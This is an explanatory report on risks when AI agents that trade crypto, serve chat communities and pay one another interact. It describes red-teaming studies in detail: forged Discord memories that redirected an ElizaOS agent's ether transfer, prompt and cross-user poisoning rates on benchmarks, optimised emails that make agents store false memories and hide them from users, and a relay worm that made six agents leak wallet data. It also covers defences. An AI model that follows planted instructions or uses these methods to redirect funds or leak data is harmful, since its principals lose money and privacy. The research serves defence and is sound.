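# Risks from interaction between AI agents that trade, manage communities and act on blockchains

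## What the agents are and what they share

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that plans and acts through tools. It can send messages, fetch web pages, run code and, if it has access to a wallet, spend cryptocurrency. Over the past two years, developers have connected many agents to blockchains and to the chat servers and forums where people discuss what to buy. These agents trade, post, answer members' questions and pay other agents for data, often without a human approving each step.

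Interaction risks are harms that arise because one agent's output becomes another agent's input. An agent acting alone can lose its owner's money through a bug or a bad guess. When other agents read what it wrote, copy its purchases or trust it because of its ratings, the harm can spread to their owners, who may never have heard of it.

An agent's principal is the person or organisation it acts for. Gong (2026), in *Agent-to-Agent Finance*, takes the word from economics, where a principal delegates a task because doing it directly would take too much effort or require knowledge the principal lacks. Software lengthens the chain of delegation, since a bank's agent may rely on one company's model, another company's data feed, a wallet operator and a further agent. Every costly step should stay within what the bank authorised. Gong usefully limits the subject to agents with the power to move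 assets, which may include a crude script with authority over a wallet but excludes a fluent customer-service bot that cannot pay for anything.

### Wallets, ledgers and permanent mistakes

A blockchain, or ledger, is a record of transactions that many computers keep in common. On a public chain such as Ethereum, anyone can read the whole record, and no single party can rewrite it. A wallet is the set of cryptographic keys that authorise spending from an address on the chain, together with the software that uses them. To make a payment, the wallet software signs a transaction with the key. The network checks the signature and the balance, but not who or what signed the transaction.

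Agents turned up early on blockchains because they face fewer barriers there than in conventional finance. Gong points out that before software can trade in conventional finance, someone has to open an account, pass identity and money-laundering checks and settle who is liable. In decentralised finance (DeFi), which means trading, lending and similar services that run on smart contracts, an agent needs only a funded address. Gong expects the first experiments to take place in DeFi for that reason, but adds that this does not make DeFi any safer.

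A smart contract is a program on a blockchain that runs as written whenever a transaction calls it. One common kind, the automated market maker, holds two assets and sets their price using a formula based on how much of each it holds. The assets are tokens, which are units of value or rights that the blockchain records. AI engineers also use "token" to mean a piece of text that a model processes. A stablecoin is a blockchain token meant to keep a fixed value, usually one US dollar.

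Finality means that nobody can undo a confirmed transaction. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) compares a transaction with an ordinary web request, such as a weather lookup. A wrong forecast does little harm and the program can ask again, but money sent by mistake is usually gone. A website's operator can also limit or cancel the access code that a program uses, whereas anyone who holds a private key controls the funds. The setting is hostile too, because on many chains other traders can see a transaction before the network confirms it and place their own orders ahead of it. Language models are an awkward fit for this setting because a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, while the chain carries out exactly what it receives.

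The damage a confused agent can do therefore depends on how much authority its principal has given it. Algithami distinguishes five arrangements: an agent may only read the chain and report, simulate transactions and draft them for a person to sign, execute transactions within delegated limits, sign on its own, or work in a group of agents that divide these jobs. Interaction matters even for an agent that only reports, since it can still mislead one that signs.

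Companies that sell wallets for agents often advertise them as making agents autonomous. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the academic blockchain initiative IC3, argues that this confuses autonomy with automation. A smart contract is autonomous in the sense that outsiders have great difficulty tampering with it or shutting it down. An agent with a wallet usually still runs on a server that an administrator can switch off. The wallet adds automation by letting the agent make payments without human approval. Switching off the agent does not recover what it has already spent.

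### One trade, step by step

ElizaOS, for example, is an open-source framework for building such agents. *Eliza* (Walters, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents it as a "Web3 friendly" operating system for agents. Web3 is the industry's term for services built on blockchains. ElizaOS connects the chat service Discord and the social network X to plugins that can act on a blockchain.

Patlan, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Real AI Agents with Fake Memories*, split an agent into four parts and match the components of ElizaOS to them. Clients and data providers handle perception: they bring in messages, prices and web pages. Evaluators look after memory. A character file, which describes the persona the agent should adopt, belongs to the decision engine along with the language model. Plugins carry out actions. At any moment *t* the decision engine works from a context,

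*c*ₜ = (*p*ₜ, *d*ₜ, *k*, *h*ₜ),

where *p* is what users ask, *d* is outside data, *k* is fixed background knowledge and *h* is the stored history of past interactions. The model turns this context into probabilities over possible sequences of actions, and the agent takes the likeliest.

Suppose a principal gives an ElizaOS agent 5,000 dollars in stablecoins, adds it to a project's Discord server and tells it to buy the project's token if the news is good and the price is under 12 cents. A member of the server writes that an exchange is about to list the token, and the Discord client passes the message to the agent. A data provider reads from the blockchain that an automated market maker holds 100,000 stablecoins and 1,000,000 tokens, which gives a price of 10 cents. The framework also fetches related messages from memory.

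The model receives all of this as text. The principal's instruction, the stranger's rumour and the remembered conversation are in the same context, and the model has to determine which to follow. If it wrongly treats other material as an instruction, the result is a prompt injection. Ordinarily, it interprets the rumour as good news, compares the price with the limit and outputs a request to swap 1,000 stablecoins for tokens.

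The model in an ElizaOS agent calls a plugin, which signs the transaction. ElizaOS keeps private keys where the model cannot see them, so nobody can get the model to reveal them. But the model decides when to call the plugin, and Patlan and colleagues exploited this to make an agent send them real cryptocurrency.

Once the network confirms the swap, the market maker holds 101,000 stablecoins. A common design keeps the product of its two holdings constant, so, ignoring fees, it now has about 990,099 tokens and the agent receives the other 9,901. The price has risen from 10 cents to about 10.2 cents. The agent then announces its purchase on Discord and X, and the framework stores the exchange in memory. The agent uses the same memory on every platform, so a remark on Discord can affect what it later does on X.

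Patlan and colleagues use the formula *c*ₜ₊₁ = *F*(*c*ₜ, *a*ₜ) to describe how a single agent's action *a* changes the context *c* for its next decision. With two agents, the first agent's action also becomes part of the second agent's outside data, *d*. The second agent then sees a cheerful post, a purchase on the public ledger and a 2 percent price rise. It may well count these as three separate reasons to buy, although all three result from one agent's reaction to one rumour.

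### OpenClaw and Moltbook

ElizaOS developed around crypto trading. OpenClaw is a general-purpose personal assistant that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published, under another name, in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer, sends prompts to an outside model such as Claude, DeepSeek or one of OpenAI's GPT models, and receives instructions through a chat app such as Signal or Telegram. Users extend it with skills, which are folders of written instructions that explain how to do a task and which tools to call. Other people write many of these skills. OpenClaw needs broad permissions to be of much use, often including access to email and calendars. Version 2.0, released in August 2026, still does not automatically isolate untrusted code from the rest of the machine.

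Many OpenClaw agents post on Moltbook, an internet forum that the entrepreneur Matt Schlicht launched on 28 January 2026. Only agents are supposed to post, comment and vote there, while people observe. The forum sorts discussions into topic groups called submolts. According to Schlicht, agents check it about every half hour. Meta bought the site in March 2026. By early June it had about 2.9 million registered agents, of which some 207,000 had passed its check for a human owner.

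The large number of accounts on Moltbook is weak evidence of many independent agents, and a striking post there may owe more to the person who prompted it than to any model. In February, researchers at the security firm Wiz found that the 1.5 million agents then on the site belonged to only 17,000 owners, or about 88 agents each. The Wired journalist Reece Rogers, a human, was able to post by copying the commands that agents use. Other reporters concluded that many of the most widely shared posts came from people telling their agents what to write. Moltbook later introduced a puzzle that a model can solve faster than a person, but a person can have a model solve it.

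### How agents find and pay one another

To get something from a stranger's agent, an agent has to find that agent, assess it and pay it. Three separate pieces of infrastructure have developed for these tasks.

Google announced Agent2Agent (A2A), an open protocol for messages between agents, in April 2025 and passed it to the Linux Foundation two months later. Each agent publishes an Agent Card, a short machine-readable description of what it can do and how to reach it. Agents from different companies can then exchange tasks without sharing their internal workings. Allen and colleagues note that whoever runs the agent writes its card, and nothing in the card shows that the description is true.

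ERC-8004 is an Ethereum standard for public registries of agents' identities, reputations and validations, so that an agent can look up an unfamiliar agent before dealing with it. x402 is a protocol that lets an agent pay for a web request, usually in stablecoins, as part of the request itself. Its name comes from status code 402, "Payment Required", which the web's designers reserved for a system of very small payments that never caught on. Allen and colleagues attribute that failure to people rather than to the payment systems, because deciding whether an article is worth three cents takes more effort than three cents is worth. Websites came to rely on advertising instead. An agent can quickly decide whether to pay, under a policy that its principal sets once.

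Together, these pieces let agents do business in ways that have little precedent. In Gong's illustration, one agent buys market data from a second, orders an analysis from a third, pays another service to execute the trade and stores the records with yet another. Each seller may also buy from others. Nobody designed the resulting network as a whole, and Allen and colleagues observe that a group of agents from different developers has no natural central point of control.

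### What the agents have in common

Agents affect one another through a fairly short list of shared things, and the members of the list differ in who can alter them.

| What agents share | Who can change it | How it affects other agents |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | Anyone whose messages an agent stores | The agent retrieves old entries during later tasks, on other platforms and for other users; several agents may also draw on one store |
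| Message channels | Any member of the server or forum, human or agent | Every agent in the channel reads the same posts |
| Public ledger data | Anyone who pays for a transaction | Agents watch addresses and copy, avoid or anticipate them |
| Reputation scores | Whoever can leave feedback, under one name or many | Agents choose their trading partners by score |
| Market prices | Anyone who trades | Agents treat a price as information and act on it |
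| Underlying models | The companies that train them | Agents on the same model tend to respond alike to the same input |

Most of what these agents share is open by design. A forum is of little use if newcomers cannot post, and anyone can trade in a public market. An attacker can therefore often reach an agent without breaking into anything, and may need only to make a post, a payment or a purchase.

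Unlike the other items on the list, a shared model can affect agents that have no contact with each other. Two agents whose owners have never met can make the same mistake in the same minute because they run on the same model. Switching to a different model may help less than expected. Allen and colleagues cite work in which prompts that broke one model's safeguards also broke those of others, and they suspect that AI agents have less natural diversity than people do. They support part of this with only an anecdote, that different models write similar filler, so the suspicion is reasonable but still needs measuring.

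### Why safe agents can make an unsafe group

A group of agents may be unsafe even if each agent is safe by itself, so developers cannot rely only on testing agents individually. The reason is emergent behaviour, which *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines as behaviour of a whole system that nobody can deduce from its components one by one, because it arises from their interaction.

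Suppose a thousand principals each tell an agent to sell a token if its price drops by 10 percent. The rule is prudent, and any one of the agents would pass an examiner's test. But if the price does drop by 10 percent, all the agents sell, the price falls much further, and most of them sell for far less than the price the rule was meant to secure. This can happen without any agent malfunctioning or anyone attacking the system.

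Darius and colleagues also hold that bad behaviour in a component need not produce a bad outcome for the system. One agent that misreads a rumour does little harm if the others check the rumour. So the structure of the system, meaning which agents read which others, how quickly, and whether any of them disagree, matters as much as the agents themselves. The study uses scenarios about electricity grids and social welfare, so it supports the claim that such failures are possible but doesn't estimate how often they happen.

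The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (February 2025) sorts the failures by what the agents are trying to achieve. Miscoordination is a failure to cooperate despite shared goals. For example, two agents that manage one community's funds might both pay the same bill because neither knew of the other's payment. Conflict is a failure to cooperate because goals differ, as when trading agents outbid one another for a place in the queue until the fees wipe out the profit. Collusion is cooperation that is undesirable for everyone else, as when competing sellers' agents settle on a high price. Better communication between agents should reduce miscoordination, but it could also make collusion easier.

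The report also names seven conditions that bring such failures about: private information; the structure of the network; competition that rewards bad behaviour; feedback between agents that adapt to one another; difficulty in making trustworthy commitments; new goals or abilities that only the group has; and security weaknesses that exist only where there are several agents. The last matters a lot on blockchains and forums. If a thief plants an instruction in one agent and that agent passes it on, the thief is exploiting the links between the agents. This doesn't fit easily into a classification based on the agents' own goals, because the agents are hardly miscoordinating, fighting or colluding.

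### How far adoption has come

Agents handle real money, but the amounts are modest by the standards of finance. Truth Terminal, an early agent whose philosophical posts on X won it a 50,000-dollar grant in Bitcoin from the investor Marc Andreessen, had a portfolio of 37.5 million dollars in December 2024. Patlan and colleagues put the assets controlled by ElizaOS bots at more than 25 million dollars a few months later. Market valuations were much higher. Allen and colleagues report that the project behind ElizaOS reached a peak market value of 2.7 billion dollars, while the assets it managed peaked at 22.9 million, less than a hundredth as much.

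The evidence on payments between agents is mixed. *AI agents are on a shopping spree* (Grigera Naón, 2026) cites a count by the analytics firm Chainalysis of more than 138 million agent payments on Base, a blockchain with close ties to the exchange Coinbase. A month earlier, *Is there an agentic payments bubble?* (Adams, 2026) reported that volume on x402 was down 93 percent in 2026, even as many payment start-ups were entering the market. Both reports can be true, because a running total keeps rising even when new activity declines, and many payments of a fraction of a cent add up to little money. The fall in volume is probably the better guide to current demand, though the large total does show that the payment technology works.

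Allen and colleagues conclude that AI and crypto are "still in the very early stages of meaningful integration". They see promise in crypto payments for agents, because the fees are low and the payer need not be a human account holder. But they think the industry has so far shown that such payments are feasible, and has not yet shown with numbers that they are better than centralised alternatives. Agents can also already use ordinary payment systems through software. IC3's industry partners helped to pay for the survey, several of its authors work at blockchain companies, and one of its two editors is chief scientist at Chainlink Labs. Any bias should therefore favour crypto, which gives the survey's cautious conclusion some weight.

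Conventional finance has been even slower to let software act alone. Gong cites a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority in which 75 percent of the UK financial firms that responded already used AI. Of the uses they reported, 55 percent involved some automated decision-making, but only a small share were fully autonomous.

Low adoption limits both the harm agents can do to one another today and how much anyone can have observed. In February 2025, before OpenClaw or Moltbook existed, the Cooperative AI Foundation wrote that most of the dynamics it described had not yet emerged.

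## Instructions planted in shared memory

In a test on 4 March 2025, Patlan and colleagues sent a message on Discord to an agent built with the ElizaOS framework. About a minute later, they asked the same agent on X to send some ether, Ethereum's currency, and gave it a correct address. The agent sent the ether to the wrong address because the framework had saved the Discord message and retrieved it while the agent was handling the request on X. Nobody had broken into the agent's server or wallet.

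### Which part of the context an attack alters

An attacker who cannot access the model or the keys can still add text, δ, to one of the four parts of an agent's context: users' prompts (*p*), outside data (*d*), fixed knowledge (*k*) or stored history (*h*). The attacker aims to make the agent likely to do something that would have been illegitimate in the original context.

| Attack | Context after the attack | Where the attacker writes |
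|---|---|---|
| Direct prompt injection | (*p* + δ, *d*, *k*, *h*) | In a message to the agent |
| Indirect prompt injection | (*p*, *d* + δ, *k*, *h*) | In a web page, post or data feed that the agent reads |
| Memory injection | (*p*, *d*, *k*, *h* + δ) | In the stored history |

An attacker can plant instructions in the saved history in two ways. An attacker with access to the database can edit the history directly. Patlan and colleagues did this in a test on the Cosmos blockchain network, where they added a false instruction to an agent's records and the agent then redirected a transfer of test coins. An attacker without access can send an ordinary prompt injection and let the framework save it. Memory injection is therefore often a delayed prompt injection, in which text received during one task does damage during another.

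None of these attacks alters *k*, but attackers can alter fixed material too. Patlan and colleagues mention an earlier hack that changed agents' character files so that the agents promoted fraudulent tokens.

### A reply that moved real money

The simplest attack in the study altered only *d* and did not need memory. Patlan and colleagues gave an ElizaOS agent an X account and a wallet on Sepolia, an Ethereum test network whose coins have no value. They replied to one of the agent's posts, asking for a small transfer to an address they claimed to own, and the agent sent it. When they repeated the request for Ethereum's main network, the agent sent real ether.

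As a simple defense, the researchers then put markers around text from X and told the model to treat anything inside them as data, never as instructions. This stopped the attack unless the agent's owner had recently made a genuine transfer through another channel. When that had happened, no warning they wrote into the prompt could block the malicious request, because it resembled the earlier payment in the model's history.

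This led the researchers to the memory itself, which ElizaOS kept in one external database for every session, user and app.

### From Discord to X

To exploit this database, the attacker first posted a long message on Discord. Most of it imitated ElizaOS's records of past conversations, including an invented exchange in which the agent agreed to send all future transfers to one address. The last line was a harmless question about flowers. The agent answered only the question, but the framework stored the whole message.

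A different account on X then asked the agent to send 0.001 ether to an address. The framework loaded the shared history, so the model received an honest request in *p* and a false precedent in *h*. The model followed the precedent and called the wallet plugin with the attacker's address. The plugin signed the transaction because it could not independently check what the user had asked for. The agent named the wrong address in its public reply, but a user who noticed could not have reversed the payment once the network confirmed it.

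Eight months later, the same group described the case in *MURMUR* (Patlan, Sheng and colleagues, 2025) as a transfer of actual cryptocurrency. This is a little misleading, because the transaction they cite took place on Sepolia, a test network. Real ether moved only in the attack through a reply on X. The Discord method does not depend on which network is used, so it would presumably work with real money too, but the researchers did not demonstrate that.

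ElizaOS refused many blunt injections, and its logged refusals made it more likely to refuse again. A shared history can therefore protect an agent as well as corrupt it. But neither ElizaOS nor the model checked who had written an entry, so a forged record counted as much as a genuine one.

ElizaOS has some checks on transactions. *SoK* (Romandini, Mazzocca and colleagues, 2025), a survey of AI agents for blockchains, describes components that score the risk of a proposed operation and block it if the score is too poor. But the scores depend on a token's performance and on market conditions, so these checks could stop an agent from buying a dubious token but might not stop it from sending ether to the wrong person.

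### CrAIBench

Patlan and colleagues built CrAIBench to measure how often such attacks work, which a few successes on one framework could not show. It contains 135 simulated blockchain tasks that take several steps, with 564 attacks on them, and 31 single-step tasks with 121 attacks. The tasks cover trading, basic operations such as transfers, and the affairs of decentralised autonomous organisations (DAOs), groups that govern funds or software by votes recorded through smart contracts. An attack succeeds if the agent carries out the attacker's goal, for example by changing a vote or buying a different token.

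The researchers ran four models on the multi-step tasks under three sets of standing instructions. The default set had no special warnings. The security set told the agent to beware of harmful instructions in outside data and in its memory. The confirmation set told it to get the user's explicit approval before any transaction. All three used markers to separate retrieved text from instructions. In the trading tasks, with 390 attacks of each type, the success rates were as follows.

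| Model | Prompt injection: default / security / confirmation | Memory injection: default / security / confirmation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 58% / 55% / 11% | 95% / 94% / 54% |
| GPT-4o | 75% / 22% / 4% | 96% / 74% / 44% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 75% / 12% / 11% | 79% / 64% / 45% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1% / 0% / 0% | 74% / 57% / 36% |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet was the strongest of the four models. Across all the multi-step tasks and all three sets of instructions, about 1 percent of prompt injections succeeded against it, compared with 55 percent of memory injections. Better models and warnings had nearly stopped prompt injection in the forms tested, but had done much less to stop memory injection.

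Patlan and colleagues attribute the gap to where the text appears to come from. A warning against outside instructions gives the model a reason to distrust a stranger's post, but a planted memory looks like the agent's own past. The security instructions explicitly mentioned memory, so the lack of a warning does not explain the gap. Some planted memories also stated that the user had already approved the action, which seemed to satisfy the requirement to seek confirmation. In the DAO tasks, GPT-4o-mini followed 89 percent of the planted memories even under the confirmation instructions.

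The figures for confirmation also make it look more effective than it is, because an agent that rarely trades gives an attacker few chances to steal. With no attack, GPT-4o completed 68 of the 78 trading tasks under the default instructions but only 11 under the confirmation instructions, presumably because it kept stopping to ask.

The two attacks were also not tested on quite equal terms. The prompt injections had the advantage of persuasive wording that used the user's name and the model's name. The memory injections were worded more neutrally, but the researchers put them straight into the agent's context as retrieved memories. CrAIBench therefore measures what an agent does once a false memory is in its context, not how hard it is to plant one.

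### Fine-tuning and other defences

Fine-tuning, which is further training on extra examples, protected the agent much better than warnings did. Patlan and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, a fairly small open model, on 3,000 ordinary requests and 2,199 blockchain requests with memory injections added. The success rate of memory injections fell from 85.1 percent to 1.7 percent. The agent did what the user wanted despite an attack in 85.1 percent of cases, up from 44.6 percent. Prompt-based defences stopped only around 30 percent of the attacks on the same model and made it less useful.

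But this test used only the 31 single-step tasks. Agents that manage money typically read a price, look up an earlier trade and then act, and each step is another chance for a false memory to affect the outcome. The test also didn't include attacks adapted to the new training. The result is encouraging because it shows that a model can learn to resist a known kind of memory injection on simple tasks, but this is well short of a general defence.

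Other safeguards work outside the model. A wallet could refuse to pay any address its owner has not approved in advance, or ask for approval by email or phone, where a forged chat history would not help the attacker. Either measure would probably have stopped the redirected payment on X. Patlan and colleagues worry about the inconvenience, since some users often pay new addresses and manual approval defeats much of the purpose of an agent. For large transfers, the added security seems worth the inconvenience.

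### Persistent agents in 2026

The models in CrAIBench are old, and their failure rates say little about current ones. Agents have changed as well: assistants such as OpenClaw now keep long-term memories by design and read email without supervision. Research from 2026 also covers the part that CrAIBench skipped, by following an attack from the first contact to the eventual harm. The chance of success is a product of three terms:

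*P*(success) = *P*(stored) × *P*(retrieved, if stored) × *P*(used, if retrieved).

An attack that passes each of three stages nine times in ten succeeds about 73 percent of the time. A high success rate at one stage can therefore make an attack look more reliable than it is. A defence can work at any stage.

Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026) tested all three stages in *Hidden in Memory*. Their attacker uses a document they control, such as a web page or a code repository, to make an assistant save a false fact about its user. The fact might be that the user always wants files uploaded to a particular server. The researchers tried one reusable template on 700 pairs of documents and goals. GPT-5.5 stored the false memory in up to 99.8 percent of cases. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stored it in only 15 of the 200 cases aimed at an agent's actions. Once an assistant had retrieved a false memory, it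 took the action the attacker wanted in 60 to 89 percent of evaluations, depending on the model. The full attack succeeded in up to 66 percent of agent tasks related to its goal.

Sonnet 4.6 looks safe in that experiment, but a stronger attack in *When Claws Remember but Do Not Tell* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) often succeeded against it. The researchers trained a model to write malicious emails by having it practise on a simulated assistant. Each attack was a single email, and it counted as a success only if the agent saved the false memory, gave the user no sign of it, and later acted on it in a new session. When agents checked the inbox on a schedule, the attack succeeded in 87.5 percent of cases on OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, and in 71.4 percent on Anthropic's Claude Code agent kit with Sonnet 4.6. Five kinds of handwritten attack never succeeded on either, so a model's resistance to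 crude attacks is evidently a poor guide to its resistance to optimised ones.

The 87.5 percent comes from 56 test cases, which were selected in a way that favoured the attacker. Zhang and colleagues began with 200 candidates and kept the 108 in which a false memory, inserted by hand, changed the behaviour of OpenClaw with GPT-5.4. This is sensible for testing delivery and concealment, but an arbitrary false memory would probably do less damage than the figure suggests.

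Existing defences did badly. DataSentinel, which inspects incoming text, missed about 92 percent of the malicious emails. AgentDoG, which audits everything an agent did during a task, missed 93 percent of the attacks on OpenClaw and 40 percent on the Claude kit. Meta-SecAlign, a model designed to ignore instructions in outside data, still stored the false memory about half the time. This is another reason to be cautious about the fine-tuning result on CrAIBench, where nobody had optimised the attack.

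Zhang and colleagues got better results from a much simpler measure, in which the user asked the agent to list what it had checked and done. On OpenClaw with GPT-5.4, the attack's success rate in sessions started by the user fell from 75 to 1.8 percent. With Sonnet 4.6 it fell less, from 48.2 to 23.2 percent. GPT-5.4 still saved the false memory in 68 percent of cases, so the request mostly exposed the attack rather than preventing it. Someone still has to read the list and delete the entry, which is least likely when the agent checks the mail while its owner is asleep.

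*Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) found that agents which resisted attacks within a single request remained vulnerable when the hostile text was stored until a later, unrelated request. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* (2026) examines agents that summarise bad material before saving it. The summary may no longer look suspicious but can still influence the agent, so the paper recommends controls on what an agent reads and writes, as well as on its final output.

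Saving only records of successful work does not reliably keep out planted instructions either. *When Successful Collaboration Becomes an Attack Surface* (2026) studies teams of agents that save full transcripts of tasks they got right, as examples for later tasks. A malicious team member can plant text in a transcript that ends with the correct answer, and the team then saves the planted text as part of a successful example. A planted memory can also spread beyond the team if it makes an agent copy it into material that other agents read.

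### One agent, several users

Most of the 2026 experiments involve an assistant with one user. The usual defence against prompt injection is for such an assistant to treat its user's words as instructions and everything else as data. This defence fails for agents on Discord or Slack that have to take instructions from every member of a group, because an attacker may be one of the members.

MURMUR tests this problem, which it calls cross-user poisoning. A language model plays the members of a group who share an agent for office work, Slack messages or airline bookings. One member announces a false policy, and the attack succeeds if the agent applies it while serving somebody else. The success rate was 69 percent for GPT-4.1 and 85 percent for Claude Sonnet 4. An input filter reduced these figures to 43 and 56 percent. In the Slack tasks, ordinary prompt injections worked on the same two models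 at most 2 percent of the time, while cross-user poisoning worked 82 and 98 percent of the time.

Part of that gap may exist because the poisoned messages used a new template, while the ordinary injections followed well-known patterns that developers have had time to train against. The new template was not subtle, since it imitated notices from a system administrator and entries in the agent's memory. Still, Patlan and colleagues also made the method work on two real products, ElizaOS and a group-chat assistant called Continua, on their own Discord server. Continua added an attacker's link to another user's reminder.

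When five tasks ran at once, most successful attacks affected at least four of them. The researchers attribute this to models learning to distinguish the system, the user and the assistant, but not one user from another. They then sorted users into groups by task and showed the agent only the relevant group's history, and no attack succeeded across groups. With this method, GPT-4.1's success rate on legitimate Slack tasks fell from 81 to 67 percent, but its success rate on office tasks rose slightly. The method also doesn't protect users from an attacker in their own group, and someone with many accounts could join every group.

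### Contamination without an attacker

Shared memory can cause harm even if every user is honest. Suppose a member of a trading community tells the community's agent that "our wallet" means the one set up for this month's competition, which is correct for that member's request. If the agent saves this definition in shared memory and applies it when the treasurer later asks for a payment from "our wallet", the money comes from the wrong wallet.

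Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *No Attacker Needed*, measured such errors using GPT-4o. They wrote 34 reasonable conventions for one user to introduce, then gave the agent related tasks from other users that it could complete correctly without the conventions. Some conventions changed the meaning of a term, such as "last year" for the past 12 months. Others changed how the agent processed data, for example by rounding costs, or changed its whole procedure. In one Slack case, a user approved leaving out messages with links, and the agent later left them out when another user asked for a count of all messages.

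With unfiltered shared memory, the earlier conversation changed 57 to 71 percent of the later results, depending on the dataset. The researchers chose conventions that would cause errors and paired them with tasks where they could matter, so these rates do not show how often such accidents happen in practice. They do show that the agent kept poor track of whose rule it was following. GPT-4o is an old model, and a newer one may do better.

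Yang and colleagues tried removing personal conventions before the agent saved anything. In the Slack tasks, contamination fell from 57 to 6 percent. It fell less for an agent that queried hospital databases and saved its code for reuse, from 71 to 33 percent on one database and from 60 to 41 percent on the other. The filter deleted the sentence about rounding but left the rounding in the saved code. This matters for trading agents because they may well reuse old scripts.

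A more direct remedy is to track which user each memory belongs to. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes tests with synthetic users in which dividing the store by user, or checking ownership before the agent saw a record, stopped one user's entries from reaching another. Those tests concerned disclosure, but the same separation should also block a stranger's rounding rule or payment address. It would also prevent the agent from using what it learns from one member's work to help another, which is often why a group shares an agent.

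Accidents may be harder to notice than attacks. On the simpler hospital database, 98 percent of the failures from contamination were wrong answers with no error message. A redirected payment leaves an unfamiliar address on the ledger, but a wrong total has no such visible sign, and the user who receives it may never have seen the conversation that produced it.

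## Messages that copy themselves from agent to agent

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from one machine to another, usually by exploiting a software flaw. An agent worm is a message that causes each agent that receives it to send it to other agents. It can consist entirely of ordinary sentences, because it spreads by getting agents to use tools they already have. *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm that learns as it spreads* (Mogensen, 2026) describes a prototype of conventional malware driven by AI, rather than an agent worm.

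An agent worm needs agents that obey requests from other agents, can find more agents (through a directory or a shared channel, for example), and have permission to message them. Useful agents tend to meet all three conditions. Developers can limit these abilities but can hardly remove them, because an agent that ignored every other agent could not buy data from one or arrange a meeting with one. A worm can spread within a single conversation without using memory, but if it includes a memory injection, an agent may still be spreading it days later.

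### A relay game on Microsoft's platform

Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on a live internal platform with more than 100 agents. Each agent acted for a human principal, ran on GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 or a version of GPT-5, and woke every few minutes on a timer. The agents posted in a public forum, sent direct messages, scheduled meetings, paid one another from wallets and traded in a marketplace. They also voted on one another's posts, and an agent with a low score lost access to some tools. The agents had weeks of shared history by the time of the tests, which also covered smears, false corroboration and questions relayed through innocent agents.

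In the worm test, the attacker sent one message to one agent and took no further action. The attacker had framed the message as a relay game, with instructions to look up private data about the wallet of the agent's principal, send the data back, choose another agent from the directory and forward the same instructions. All six agents in the test group did so. After six hops, the message returned to the first agent and began another round. It circulated for more than twelve minutes and stopped only when the agents reached their action limits.

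The worm also used more than 100 model calls, which the platform billed to the victims' principals, and consumed the allowance of actions that the agents needed for their real work. The platform's 30-minute wait between posts didn't slow the worm, presumably because the rule did not apply to direct messages.

Less than a week later, Huang, Payne and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Whimsical Strategies Break AI Agents* that such messages had passed through more than 100 agents. The original report gives six agents and more than 100 model calls, on a platform with more than 100 agents, so the later paper probably mixed up the numbers. One described run with six agents shows that a worm can work on a platform with realistic features, but it is too little data to estimate a success rate or to tell whether agents on the newer models were harder to infect.

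### The arithmetic of spread

Epidemiologists describe an outbreak by its reproduction number, *R*, the average number of new cases that each case causes. For a worm, suppose each affected agent messages *m* others and a share *p* of them comply. Then

*R* = *m* × *p*.

Take some invented numbers. If each agent messages three others and 40 percent comply, *R* is 3 × 0.4 = 1.2. The first agent infects 1.2 others on average, they infect 1.44, and so on. After ten rounds the expected total is about 32 agents and still rising. If each agent messages only two others, *R* is 0.8 and every round is smaller than the last. The expected total, counting the first agent, is then

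1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + … = 1 / (1 − 0.8) = 5.

A small change in how many messages an agent sends can therefore determine whether an outbreak stays small or becomes an epidemic. But these are averages, and chance matters a lot at the start of an outbreak. With three messages and a 40 percent chance of compliance each time, all three recipients refuse in about 22 percent of cases, and the worm stops spreading immediately. If every recipient's response is independent, about 56 percent of such outbreaks eventually die out by chance, even though *R* is above 1. An attacker can get around this by starting several outbreaks.

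The formula leaves out repeat contacts. In a small group, more and more messages go to agents that already have the worm, so fewer agents are newly affected. Messages can still keep circulating, as they did in Microsoft's test. The message in that test asked each agent to forward it to just one other, so *R* could not exceed 1 and the worm could not multiply. It kept circulating because every agent complied, including those that had seen it before. A version that asked for three recipients could have used up the action limits of a much larger group.

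It also treats all agents as alike. Some have far more contacts than others, and agents running the same model tend to respond the same way. An average compliance rate of 40 percent might mean that nearly every agent on one popular model complies while nearly every other agent refuses. The worm would then spread quickly among agents on that model, though the average suggests a moderate risk for everyone.

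### Hop limits, rate limits and quarantine

Microsoft Research recommends three controls that operators of agent platforms could adopt, and each affects a different part of the arithmetic.

A rate limit restricts how many messages an agent may send in a given time. If it prevents the third message in the example above, *R* falls from 1.2 to 0.8 and the outbreak should die out. If it only delays the third message, *R* stays the same and the worm spreads more slowly. The delay is still useful if somebody uses the time to find and clean the affected agents.

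Quarantine cuts off an agent that the platform suspects of spreading a worm. If the platform isolates each agent after its first message, *m* is 1 and *R* is 0.4. Detection must be quick for this to work, and it must be accurate because a false alarm blocks an uninfected agent from trading or answering its principal.

A hop limit caps the number of times a message can be forwarded, without changing *R*. With *R* at 1.2 and a limit of three hops, the expected total is 1 + 1.2 + 1.44 + 1.73, or about 5.4 agents. A considerable advantage is that nobody has to recognise the message as malicious. However, the platform has to recognise each copy as a copy, which becomes difficult if agents rewrite the message in their own words.

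Microsoft proposed these controls after its tests and did not measure how well they work. Action limits ended the relay, which is some evidence for rate limits, but by then all six agents had given up their data. A limit meant to stop worms would have to be much tighter, and would hinder agents with good reasons to contact many others.

Agents can also learn to refuse, which lowers *p*. On Microsoft's platform, a few agents began to warn others about suspicious messages without being specifically told to. One wrote a manifesto on privacy that became a top post, and other agents later echoed its wording when they refused attacks that had worked before. Good advice can evidently spread through the same channels as a worm. There was no controlled comparison, so it is hard to know how much protection the advice gave.

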